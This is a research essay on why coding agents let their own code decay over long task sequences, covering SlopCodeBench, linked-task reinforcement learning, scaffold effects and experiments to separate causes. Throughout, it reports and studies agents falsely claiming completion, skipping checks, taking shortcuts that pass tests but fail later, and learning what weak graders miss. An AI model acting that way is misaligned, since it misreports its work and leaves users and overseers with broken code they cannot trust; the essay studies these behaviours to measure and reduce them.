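### What SlopCodeBench measures

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the structure. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, then has to add support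 for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. An agent that designed its first version around Python alone has to rework it.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple "if" or loop. Each function has a mass

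mass = CC × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose the two original functions in the sales program each have a CC of 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 16. Neither has a CC above 10, so erosion is 0. If the three edits take the first function to a CC of 12 and 49 lines, its mass is 84 and erosion is 84/(84 + 16) = 0.84. If the agent had spread the same work over several functions with a CC of 4, erosion would still be 0.

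Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8 per cent of checkpoints. A checkpoint fails if any test from an earlier one fails, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail too. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 per cent when only each checkpoint's new tests were counted, and 66.8 per cent on the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows outright. Its low overall score therefore comes largely from edge cases and faults left over from earlier checkpoints.

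Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that grew to 240 lines over the next seven checkpoints. The first version used a standard library to read the program's options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

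Duplicated code nearly doubled over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. So most of the growth in verbosity came from copying, as in the sales program.

### Human code also decays

Human programmers let code decay too. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

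| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs. The two differed more in how eroded and verbose the code was, and in how fast it got worse. But each step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step between two sampled commits in a human project could be a small fix or a year's work. The projects also differ in size, and one overgrown function can hold most of the complexity in a small program but not in a large one. Giving human programmers the same 36 problems would be a fairer comparison.

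Another possible cause is that models learn from public code before reinforcement learning, and much of that code is poor. If agents reproduced the average project in this sample, their code would have an erosion of about 0.34. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged about the same, at 0.33. However, the sample leaves out unmaintained scripts and coursework, which models probably also learn from.

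Public code doesn't easily explain the differences between models. GPT 5.5's programs had an average erosion of 0.49, and Claude Opus 4.6's had 0.75. The models' developers probably drew on similar public code, so later training or the different scaffolds are likelier explanations. The two models also passed almost the same share of core tests, which suggests that general coding ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

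### Asking for cleaner code

Agents may know how to write maintainable code but fail to do so because training never rewarded it. If so, asking them for it should help. Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as functions that do everything and long chains of "if" and "else". The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, and then refactor it (restructure the code without changing what it does).

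| Model | Erosion: standard prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first | Checkpoints passed: standard prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The erosion figures are averages over whole runs. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to a third in the starting levels, but the body gives up to 62 per cent for erosion and 35 per cent for verbosity. The researchers conclude that the prompts gave agents a cleaner start without slowing the decline. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish under the anti-slop prompt.

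The results support part of the claim. GPT 5.5 more than halved its erosion when asked, so it had an ability it wasn't using by default. But restructuring a working program may take a different skill from writing a clean first version, and agents may lack that skill.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt could also explain some of the decline. From the second checkpoint onwards, it included the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." An agent that obeyed would leave a poor structure in place. But the plan-first prompt had no such line and asked for refactoring every time, and the researchers report that the decline continued there too. Adding a checkpoint that asks agents only to improve the code's structure would test that skill more directly.

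GPT 5.5 passed 29 checkpoints with the standard prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. If cleaner code does pass less often, a reward based only on tests would favour the messier style. The evidence for this is mixed. One early error can fail every later checkpoint, and when only new tests counted, the anti-slop prompt lowered GPT 5.5's score from 28.1 to 24.0 per cent but raised GPT 5.4's from 23.5 to 25.5 per cent.

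It's also possible that some developers reward maintainable code. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards as common, and proposes shifting credit from the worse passing attempts to the better ones. But Cursor rewarded coding style when it trained Composer 2, and that model's erosion in SlopCodeBench was still 0.72. Cursor's reward may not have covered function size, and there is no matching model trained without the reward to compare it with.

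*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a study in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to produce empty code or comments. The review found no well-documented study that ran reinforcement learning with a reward model trained to judge maintainability and then measured the results independently. The claim that agents would write maintainable code if training rewarded it therefore remains largely untested in public research.

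### Whether poor structure causes later failures

In SlopCodeBench, the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. The programs were also larger by then and the requests were different, so poor structure may not be the reason.

Erosion, the concentration of complexity in a program, had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines in the program correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50), so longer programs tended to have lower pass rates and cost more to extend.

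Two studies tested causation more directly by varying who wrote the earlier code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the bodies of certain functions in real projects and had agents write new ones. The same model then attempted a later issue twice, once with the agent's version of the functions and once with the original developers' version. Both versions passed the existing tests.

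The four models usually did worse on agent-written code than on the developers' code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases, only one of the two versions led to a successful fix, and 64 per cent of the time it was the developers'. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these cases are due to chance, but chance should favour neither version.

Differences in how the earlier code checked inputs or handled errors predicted which version led to the fix, but its complexity and length didn't. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the developers' function reported an error. When the agent had changed such behaviour, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to a fix were 1.8 times as high. The existing tests hadn't caught these differences, so they resemble undetected mistakes more than untidy structure.

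In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes. The agents attempted each later change starting from the developers' code and also from their own. Their success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

In two-thirds of cases, the agent's starting code already failed hidden tests from earlier changes. Where it passed them all, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents starting from their own code completed the new task without breaking the old ones 2.3 percentage points more often, with a confidence interval from 0.9 points worse to 5.5 better. This agrees with the BOBA-Bench finding that undetected mistakes, rather than agent authorship as such, cause most of the disadvantage.

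Pan and colleagues found little sign that a quick patch adds work to every later change, as the patch example assumed. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it typically used only about 3 per cent more tokens on its own code. But this comparison leaves out the tasks the agent failed because of its own code. The developers' patches were also small, changing a median of only 17 lines, and three changes of that size are unlikely to produce a 240-line main function.

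In one of their cases, a shortcut passed its tests but caused trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which no longer has the old command xrange. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places its task used, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. Code the project added later relied on the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task, which was about something else. Longer sequences of tasks would give such shortcuts more time to cause failures.

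Poor structure may also make agents do more work without causing failures. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 changes written by agents. Agents that reviewed code with poorer structure took more turns and read more text, but did not make more comments. This association comes from an exploratory part of the study. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers could restructure an eroded program without changing its behaviour, then have an agent attempt the same next request on both versions.

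### Longer sequences of changes

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a web server that stores and returns data, then revise it over 100 turns. Each turn combined five changes, such as adding a field or renaming a type of record. The run ended at the first failure the agent couldn't repair.

GLM-5, the best of seven open models, passed an average of 6.2 turns in its best scaffold without feedback from the hidden tests. If the risk of failure is the same at every turn, that means about 86 per cent reliability per turn. Agents often failed because they checked data too strictly or too loosely, for instance by accepting an empty value in a required field. These failures happen early, while the program is still small, so they are unlikely to come from accumulated disorder in the code.

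On StaminaBench, detailed feedback helped GLM-5 keep extending a growing program for much longer. In one scaffold, with two retries per turn, it averaged 57 turns when it saw detailed error messages and 10.7 when it learned only that some test had failed. Stronger models' programs reached about 6,000 lines. StaminaBench doesn't measure code structure, so the code may still have become more tangled and harder to change.

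Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, instead had agents bring existing Python projects up to a later version. Each of its 100 tasks spans an average of 71 commits and 233 days of real development. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The score gives later rounds more weight:

score = Σ γ^i · a_i / Σ γ^i

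Here a_i is the agent's progress towards passing all the tests by round i, and γ is at least 1. Unlike a discount factor, a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the first agent leads by 0.60 to 0.57. With γ = 2, the second leads by 0.67 to 0.60.

GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the rankings as γ rose, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. The researchers conjecture that the models' developers trained them differently. But an agent can gain from a higher γ just by starting slowly, whether or not its code is easier to maintain.

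Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, completed more than half this way. On solved tasks, code from 15 of the models scored better than the developers' code on Pylint, which checks surface conventions such as naming and line length. Code from all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. Conventions are easy to check automatically, so they may be easier to teach than good structure, but the benchmark doesn't test why the two scores differ.

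### Why agents leave old code alone

Training that penalises breakage could discourage agents from restructuring code. Suppose a small local edit has a 90 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and reorganising the code first lowers that to 86 per cent because something may break. If the better structure made each later change 2 percentage points more likely to pass, the total gain would exceed the initial loss after three later changes. But if the training episode ends with the first change, reorganising only lowers the expected reward.

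Copying code avoids this risk because it leaves the original unchanged. This explanation fits the growth in duplicated code in SlopCodeBench and the finding in *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) that agents' proposed changes contain more redundant code than those of human developers.

But an agent may also write a second version of a function because it never found the first, especially in a new session with no memory of earlier work. Session records could help distinguish the two cases. An agent that read the existing function and then copied it chose not to change or reuse it, while one that never opened the file may not have known the function existed.

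## Does training across linked tasks change behaviour?

Training on linked tasks could give an agent a reason to reorganise old code, because each task starts from the code as the agent left it after the previous task. If short episodes cause careless work, training on linked tasks should reduce it.

An agent can improve at linked tasks by learning to cope with a mess it inherits or by learning not to leave one. The short-episode explanation predicts the second, but a higher success rate on later tasks doesn't show which happened.

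### Sessions without a reset

Romain Froger and co-authors tested training across linked tasks in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*, a paper under review for ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Voss (2026) describes the work in a news article, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. The researchers turned two benchmarks into sequences of tasks in which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carry over. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of software-engineering problems. In GAIA2, an assistant works with simulated email, calendar, messaging and shopping apps while new messages and events arrive (*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, 2026).

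Agents were less reliable in these persistent sessions. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures and doesn't say how the method divides reward among the tasks, or whether agents trained on single tasks received as much computation, so the article is weak evidence for the size or cause of the improvement.

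The evidence is firmer that agents do worse on long jobs than on the same work in pieces. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects whose later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The best model fully completed 38.5 per cent of subtasks, and no model completed a whole project. On a subset of subtasks, scored identically in both settings, agents did substantially worse within a project than in isolation. An agent in a project may have to build on a wrong number it produced earlier, so this drop doesn't show that agents became careless.

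Carried-over state can also help agents that never trained on sequences. Qin and colleagues gave agents artificial series of related problems, and for several agents the advantage of keeping their state grew on later problems. But it doesn't always help. *XferAgent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 questions with several ways of reusing past experience. The paper's own method raised accuracy from 48 to 52 per cent, but every competing memory method did worse than using no memory.

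A fair test of linked training needs a second agent that keeps its state in the same way but has trained only on single tasks. That agent's training should use as much computation as the linked training, because ordinary reinforcement learning also improves performance on long tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model solved four more SWE-Marathon projects after training than before, although nothing in its training resembled those multi-hour builds. That gain is too small to be statistically significant by itself.

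A new method for linked tasks could also seem to work well just because researchers set up the single-task baseline badly. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* warns that researchers often compare new methods with baselines that are not fully tuned. By carefully combining existing techniques and using an unchanged public dataset, Snowflake raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

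### Notes for the next task

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write notes that would help them with later tasks. In one game, the player must cross a small grid of ice without falling into a hole. The player has four buttons, one for each direction, but doesn't know which is which. The buttons keep the same directions for a series of four tasks, then change for the next series.

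After each task, the model reads a record of what happened, including its score, and rewrites a short note. Only this note carries over to the next task, as part of the model's instructions. A good note would record which button goes which way.

Each task receives credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. With S tasks numbered from 0, the return for task j is the average

R_j = (r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{S−1}) / (S − j)

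A note likewise receives credit for the tasks that come after it, plus a small reward for correct formatting. The advantage is the return minus the average return at the same position across eight attempts at the same series.

In a series of four tasks, the first task's reward makes up only a quarter of the agent's total return. An agent could explore during the first task, lowering its chance of success there by 30 percentage points, and still break even if what it learned raised its chance on each of the other three by 10 points. In single-task training, the same exploration would only lower its reward.

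The table shows how often Qwen3-8B succeeded before and after training.

| Task in the series | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth | 28% | 76% |
| Difference | 10 points | 31 points |

The model can't do much better on the first task because it starts without knowing the directions. If holes surround it on three sides, its first move is fatal three times in four. The difference between the first and fourth tasks tripled, which suggests training made the model better at writing or using notes. The trained model also did better on later tasks when the maps were larger and the series twice as long.

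These results don't show that the model learned to do worse on one task to do better on a later one. Its success on the first task more than doubled, so it didn't visibly sacrifice performance there. The main experiments compare the trained model with the same model before this training and with other Qwen models, but not with a model given the same amount of single-task training. Such a model might have used a note about the buttons just as well.

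The researchers then trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on three kinds of science and engineering problem. In one, the model had to find low-cost routes across a grid whose costs were hidden at first. Before training, it did worse on later routes than on the first, apparently because the partly revealed map and its own notes confused it. After training, it did better on the later ones. Across all three kinds of problem, the trained model clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max. But it had practised on the same kinds of problem, and the researchers ran the newer models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of linking tasks.

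Qwen3-8B trained only on the ice game also improved at an alchemy game with hidden recipes and at simulated terminal tasks. In the terminal series, however, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. Its improvement on terminal tasks may have come from something other than better notes, and Chen, Shi and colleagues call for more work on the cause.

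### Why better notes don't mean cleaner code

In the ice game, a bad move ends the attempt but damages nothing that the next task needs. The agent can leave itself a poor note, but it can't create technical debt. It also has little opportunity to claim success falsely, because it sees its score before writing the note and doesn't report to a user. Chen, Shi and colleagues measured rewards, not honesty, checking or code quality, so their results don't show whether this kind of training would teach a coding agent to keep a project maintainable over a long period.

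Linking tasks didn't remove every reason to hurry either. The Qwen3-8B training penalised the length of both the notes and the attempts. A series of four may also be too short to favour careful work. In the earlier patch example, the quick patch took less total work over four changes and more only at the fifth.

The researchers identify another problem that could matter more for software. If an agent can earn full marks on every task without using anything from earlier ones, training on the series may amount to ordinary single-task training. Linked training may therefore do little to discourage untidy code, since agents in BOBA-Bench did almost as well starting from their own code as from the developers', provided their own code had passed the hidden tests. Undetected mistakes did lower success on the next request, so linked training should do more to discourage them.

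But if agents then made fewer undetected mistakes, weak grading could explain the improvement as well as short episodes could. Snowflake found that nearly a third of the tasks in public software-engineering datasets accept a wrong patch. If such faults are independent, only about a fifth of four-task series have four sound graders:

(2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20

In a linked series, a wrong patch that the first grader accepts can still make the third task fail, which corrects the first grader's error. The agent might have learned the same thing from better tests on the first task, without a longer episode.

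### Robots that carry on from where they stopped

*CRONOS* (2026) directly compares episodic training with training that continues from one task to the next, but in robots rather than language-model agents. Two robot-control models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, had to perform four handling tasks in a row without stopping.

Continuous and episodic training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, in sequences the models had seen in training, OpenVLA succeeded 40 per cent of the time after continuous training and 26 per cent after episodic training. For SpatialVLA, the figures were 33 and 18 per cent. By the fourth task, OpenVLA's success rate was nearly twice as high after continuous training as after episodic training, and SpatialVLA's was roughly three times as high. The pattern was similar on sequences the models hadn't seen.

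The two kinds of training did equally well on the first task, so a general improvement in handling objects can't explain the later difference. But the robots trained in continuous sessions may just have had more practice at starting from awkward positions, since they began each task wherever they and the objects had ended up, rather than with the fresh scene that starts every separate episode.

Researchers could test this by swapping the models between tasks. The continuously trained model would do the first task and the episodically trained model the second, and then they would switch places. If the episodically trained model did better on the second task after the continuously trained model than after itself, continuous training had taught the continuously trained model to leave a better starting point. The same test would work for coding agents, with one agent taking over another's program.

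### Summaries written during the episode

A summary written halfway through a job is a small example of work whose benefit comes later. Cursor's training of Composer, described earlier, rewards these summaries along with the rest of the work. This extends the training horizon past the context window, but only to the end of the episode.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes environments built for the same purpose. In one, an agent makes a series of purchases for a customer over six sessions, and the environment deletes the conversation after each. Files survive, so the agent has to write down what the customer wants and what it has already bought. In another, a single software repair can span several context windows, so the agent may diagnose the fault in one window and edit the code in the next.

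The follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), makes the handover stricter. When its context is nearly full, the agent must write a file describing the state of the task. The environment then clears the entire context and gives the agent only the file's location. An agent that never opens the file starts again without knowing what it has done.

Even a model trained to write summaries can leave out a detail it later needs. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning under five ways of managing context. Their own method, GrepMem, writes summaries but also keeps a complete text log that the agent can search. On ContextBench, one of their memory tests, GrepMem scored 95 to 97 per cent, while methods that discarded information scored at most 21 per cent. On another test, BCP-Multi, it beat a summary-only method by 8.8 percentage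 points.

Every method applied reinforcement learning to the same base model, so how the scaffold stored information made a large difference even after training. This supports the context explanation for forgotten facts. The tests scored answer accuracy, but an agent with a perfect log might still report unfinished work as complete.

### The cost of long episodes

Long episodes produce fewer scores for the same computation if each episode is scored only at the end. If each task takes an hour, 3,200 agent-hours are enough for 3,200 scored attempts at single tasks, but only 800 at series of four. Chen, Shi and colleagues avoid this by scoring every task in the series. In early experiments, they added the rewards into a single score for the whole series, and the model couldn't learn the ice game effectively.

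Even with a score for every task, it is hard to tell which earlier decision caused a later failure. Suppose a careless choice makes exactly one later task 15 percentage points less likely to pass, about the effect that an undetected mistake had for GPT-6 Astra. The return adds up n later tasks, each of which otherwise passes about half the time, independently of the rest. To compare careless attempts with careful ones, and get a difference twice as large as its standard error, a developer needs

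m = 2n / 0.15² ≈ 89n

attempts of each kind. With one later task, that is 89 of each. With four it is 356, and since every attempt is also longer, the total computation is ten times as much.

If the careless choice instead lowers the chance of success on every later task by 15 percentage points, the total loss grows faster than the noise as later tasks are added. With four later tasks, 22 attempts with the careless choice and 22 without it are enough to detect the difference. An agent trained on long series of tasks should therefore learn to avoid a design that hampers every later change much sooner than it learns to avoid one that fails only when the shop starts selling abroad.

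Comparing attempts also becomes less reliable as a series goes on. In the ice game, one attempt may reach the fourth task with a correct note about the buttons and another with a wrong one. The first is then more likely to get a positive advantage even if it plays no better from there. This makes the updates noisier, though it doesn't bias them on average. Training on the alchemy game was unstable with ordinary GRPO, and Chen, Shi and colleagues had to rebalance the positive and negative updates to steady it.

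For longer series, they suggest discounting later rewards or counting only those from the next few tasks. Either would reduce the noise but also shorten the training horizon again.

Developers also need an environment they can copy and replay. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that this matters as much as being able to check the result. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase on its live site. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. For linked tasks, the imitation also has to respond realistically to everything the agent did in earlier tasks.

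*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* dropped the first version's long research searches because they were resource-intensive to run and hard to improve through reinforcement learning.

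## How to separate the four causes

Comparing short and long jobs in the records of agents already in use is less expensive than training agents on long series of tasks, but that comparison alone can't separate the four causes of careless work. Suppose a company finds false claims of completion in 10 per cent of half-hour jobs and 40 per cent of day-long ones. All four explanations predict that rise, because a day-long job runs further past the end of any training episode, contains more work that graders judge badly, gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and fills more of the context window.

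### Why failure counts can't settle the matter

Differences in difficulty can distort the counts even on a benchmark. In BOBA-Bench, requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as requests that started from working code, but the chains also differed in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 16 per cent of the chains, and all ten completed another 16 per cent. Cuadron and Gupta would have expected fewer than one such chain if the models' results had been independent. An agent working on broken code is therefore more likely to be in a hard chain, where the next request might have failed even from working code. Rerunning the same requests from the developers' code, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

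Records of daily use have further problems. People give harder jobs to agents they trust, so a better model can have more recorded failures. People also miss more faults in long jobs, which take more effort to check, so the count is too low where the problem may be worst.

Unused time, as in the linked software projects, isn't enough to identify the cause either. An agent could stop early because of a learned habit, a lenient grader in training, or a fault it didn't notice.

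A full context window is easier to check for, because researchers can see how much text the agent held when it failed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu) discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that broke down, but the breakdowns did not clearly correlate with the window filling up. This is evidence against the simplest version of the context explanation in that simulation, but it does not favour any one of the other three causes.

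Comparing the failure counts of two commercial models doesn't help separate the four causes, because outsiders can't see how the models' training episodes or graders differed, and the models also differ in many other ways.

### What each explanation predicts

An experiment can better separate the four causes by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. The table shows what each explanation predicts for careless work, which here means false claims of completion, skipped checks and messy code.

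| Change | Short episodes | Weak grading | Limited ability | Context and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training episodes, same graders | Less careless work, especially where its costs come late | Little change, unless a later task exposes what the grader missed | Improvement only if the agent learns a missing skill | Little change |
| Better grader, same episodes | Fewer faults that show at the end; delayed costs remain | Large improvement, on long jobs too | Little change | Little change |
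| More able model, same incentives in training | Fewer failures, but the same shortcuts where they pay | The same shortcuts, perhaps better hidden | Large improvement | Little change, unless the model also handles long text better |
| More free context, same job | Later stops if the agent learned to avoid truncation; otherwise no change | No change | No change | Large improvement |
| Different scaffold, same model | Change only if the scaffold alters the signs that an episode is ending | Change only if the scaffold adds an outside check | Improvement only where the scaffold does part of the work | Large change |

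An agent that learned to avoid truncation and an agent that copes badly with long text would both do better with more free context. Cognition's fix for Sonnet 4.5 would help to tell them apart because it changed only the apparent size of the context window.

Ability is the hardest factor to change on its own. Developers usually make a model more capable by training it more, and the extra training can also change what the model has learned to do for a reward.

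A test of better grading needs a separate measure of careless work, because a model can learn what its grader misses. Chen, Wang and Qu call a broader form of this concern correlated measurement bias. Researchers increasingly score the intermediate steps of long tasks, both to train agents and to evaluate them, and the two sets of scores may rest on the same mistaken ideas of progress. Chen, Wang and Qu present this as a hypothesis, since they found no training method and benchmark that demonstrably share such an error.

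Outsiders can change the context and the scaffold of a commercial model but not its training. For the other rows they need models with public weights, which are usually smaller.

### Model or scaffold

Changing a model's scaffold can change its score by more than the gains reported for many new models. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

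Chen, Wang and Qu think the most consequential open measurement problem in their survey is how to divide credit between the model and the scaffold. They found no controlled comparison that would settle it. Papers on scaffolding greatly outnumber papers on the basic agent loop, but that may only be because scaffolds are easier to change than models. Some elaborate scaffolds make agents worse, so better scaffolding can't compensate for every weakness in a model.

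They add that researchers need the full records of what agents did, because success rates alone can't separate the four causes. If an agent breaks a user's instruction, it gets the same score whether compaction had removed the instruction or the agent had ignored it while it was still in the context window, but the record can show which happened.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves.

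The reason is that some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark can't exceed

V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, W is the variance due to how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, a test with one scaffold can't get above 0.5, while a test with four could reach 0.8. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset each used only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1. They studied success rates, so the figures for false claims or skipped checks could be different.

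The amount of work the scaffold does also affects whether a test can show differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of scaffolding. When the scaffold carried out every critical step, differences between models disappeared. When the model did everything, the differences appeared, but for the weakest models a bad decision looked the same as a failure to copy records correctly. At the middle level, the scaffold did the mechanical work and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. By the same reasoning, a scaffold that blocks early exits would be a poor choice for comparing how readily two models stop early.

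### Crossing training with deployment

*Agents Learn Their Runtime* (2026) shows how to change training and scaffold separately. Its agents act by writing short Python programs. In a persistent runtime, the variables an agent creates in one step are still available in the next. A stateless runtime clears them after each step, so the agent has to print whatever it will need and rebuild it later.

The researchers collected example solutions to the same tasks in the persistent and stateless runtimes. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of examples, then tested each copy in both runtimes. In the task, called Opaque Knapsack, the agent must choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. It must inspect each item to learn its weight, value and class, and some classes aren't allowed.

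The version published in March 2026 found no statistically significant difference in solution quality across the four combinations. The agent trained on persistent examples, however, ran into missing variables in about 80 per cent of its stateless episodes. The agent trained on stateless examples used about 3.5 times as many tokens in the persistent runtime, because it repeatedly recomputed what the runtime had already stored.

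A revised version changed the finding on quality. It also varied how many tool calls the agent could make in one step. Scores are shares of the best possible value:

| Training examples | Runtime in the test | Up to 80 calls per step | Up to 25 calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
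| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With 25 calls per step, the persistent runtime raised the first agent's score by 0.59 and lowered the second's by 0.14. The difference between these two effects is

(0.66 − 0.07) − (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.73

With 80 calls it is 0.43, calculated before rounding. Neither runtime was better for both agents, so testing only one agent in both runtimes would have been misleading about the scaffold.

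The records show how the score fell to 0.07. The agent tried to inspect many items in one long loop, the limit interrupted the loop, and the runtime erased the partial results. The agent then started again from the list of items. After its first turn, it made an average of 681 inspection calls and gained information on only 2.1 new items. The same agent in the persistent runtime gained information on 13.2 new items in 89 calls. Only 3 of the 25 mismatched episodes overflowed the context window, so overflow can't explain the drop.

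The researchers then repaired the scaffold so that it kept the variables whenever the limit interrupted a step. This stopped the missing-variable errors that had followed interruptions, but the agent recovered only 17 per cent of the lost quality. When the agent was told which variables had survived, it started over less often, but its score did not improve. A scaffold can therefore trigger a failure that depends on what the agent learned in training, and repairing the scaffold may not be enough to fix it.

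The agents were fine-tuned on examples, without reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show whether a length penalty or truncation teaches an agent to hurry. The stateless examples were on average 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones, and 117 of the 1,000 stateless examples showed signs of having been cut to fit, while none of the persistent ones did. The two agents therefore differed in more than the runtime they had learned. The main results come from one run on each of 25 tasks, and two other kinds of task showed no similar collapse when the limit was lowered.

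### A worked example

The same design could also be used to study the dispute over episode length. A developer could train one copy of a model on single tasks and another on linked tasks, with the same graders and the same amount of computation, then give both copies a series of ten tasks. The table shows invented rates of false completion claims.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 10 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
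| Single tasks | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Linked tasks | 18% | 25% | 7 points |

The difference in differences is 25 − 7 = 18 points. This subtraction removes anything that raises both models' rates equally, such as a tenth task that is harder to judge. If the four rates are independent, the developer needs about 92 series from each model for the 18-point difference to be twice its standard error.

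The 18 points would be evidence that linked training changed something, but the short-episode explanation isn't the only one that fits. One check is to give each model a fresh context on the same files before task 10, as BOBA-Bench does for every request. Suppose the rates on task 10 then fall to 28 per cent for the single-task model and 22 per cent for the linked one. The difference in differences becomes

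(28 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 4 points

In that case, most of the effect depended on the accumulated conversation, and linked training had mainly taught the model to cope with a long one. If the rates stayed at 45 and 25 per cent, the conversation wouldn't be the cause. The files could still explain the difference, because each model would be working on its own earlier code. Giving both models the same files would test that. Detecting a fall from 18 points to 4 takes more data than the original comparison. The developer needs about 165 attempts in each condition for the fall to be twice its standard error.

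Testing in a different scaffold could also change the interpretation. Linked training has to carry files and messages from one task to the next, and if the test does this in the same way, the linked model has an advantage that doesn't come from giving weight to later work. Suppose that in a scaffold new to both models, the rates on task 1 stay the same but the rates on task 10 are 44 and 40 per cent. The difference in differences is then only 2 points, and most of the original effect came from familiarity with the scaffold.

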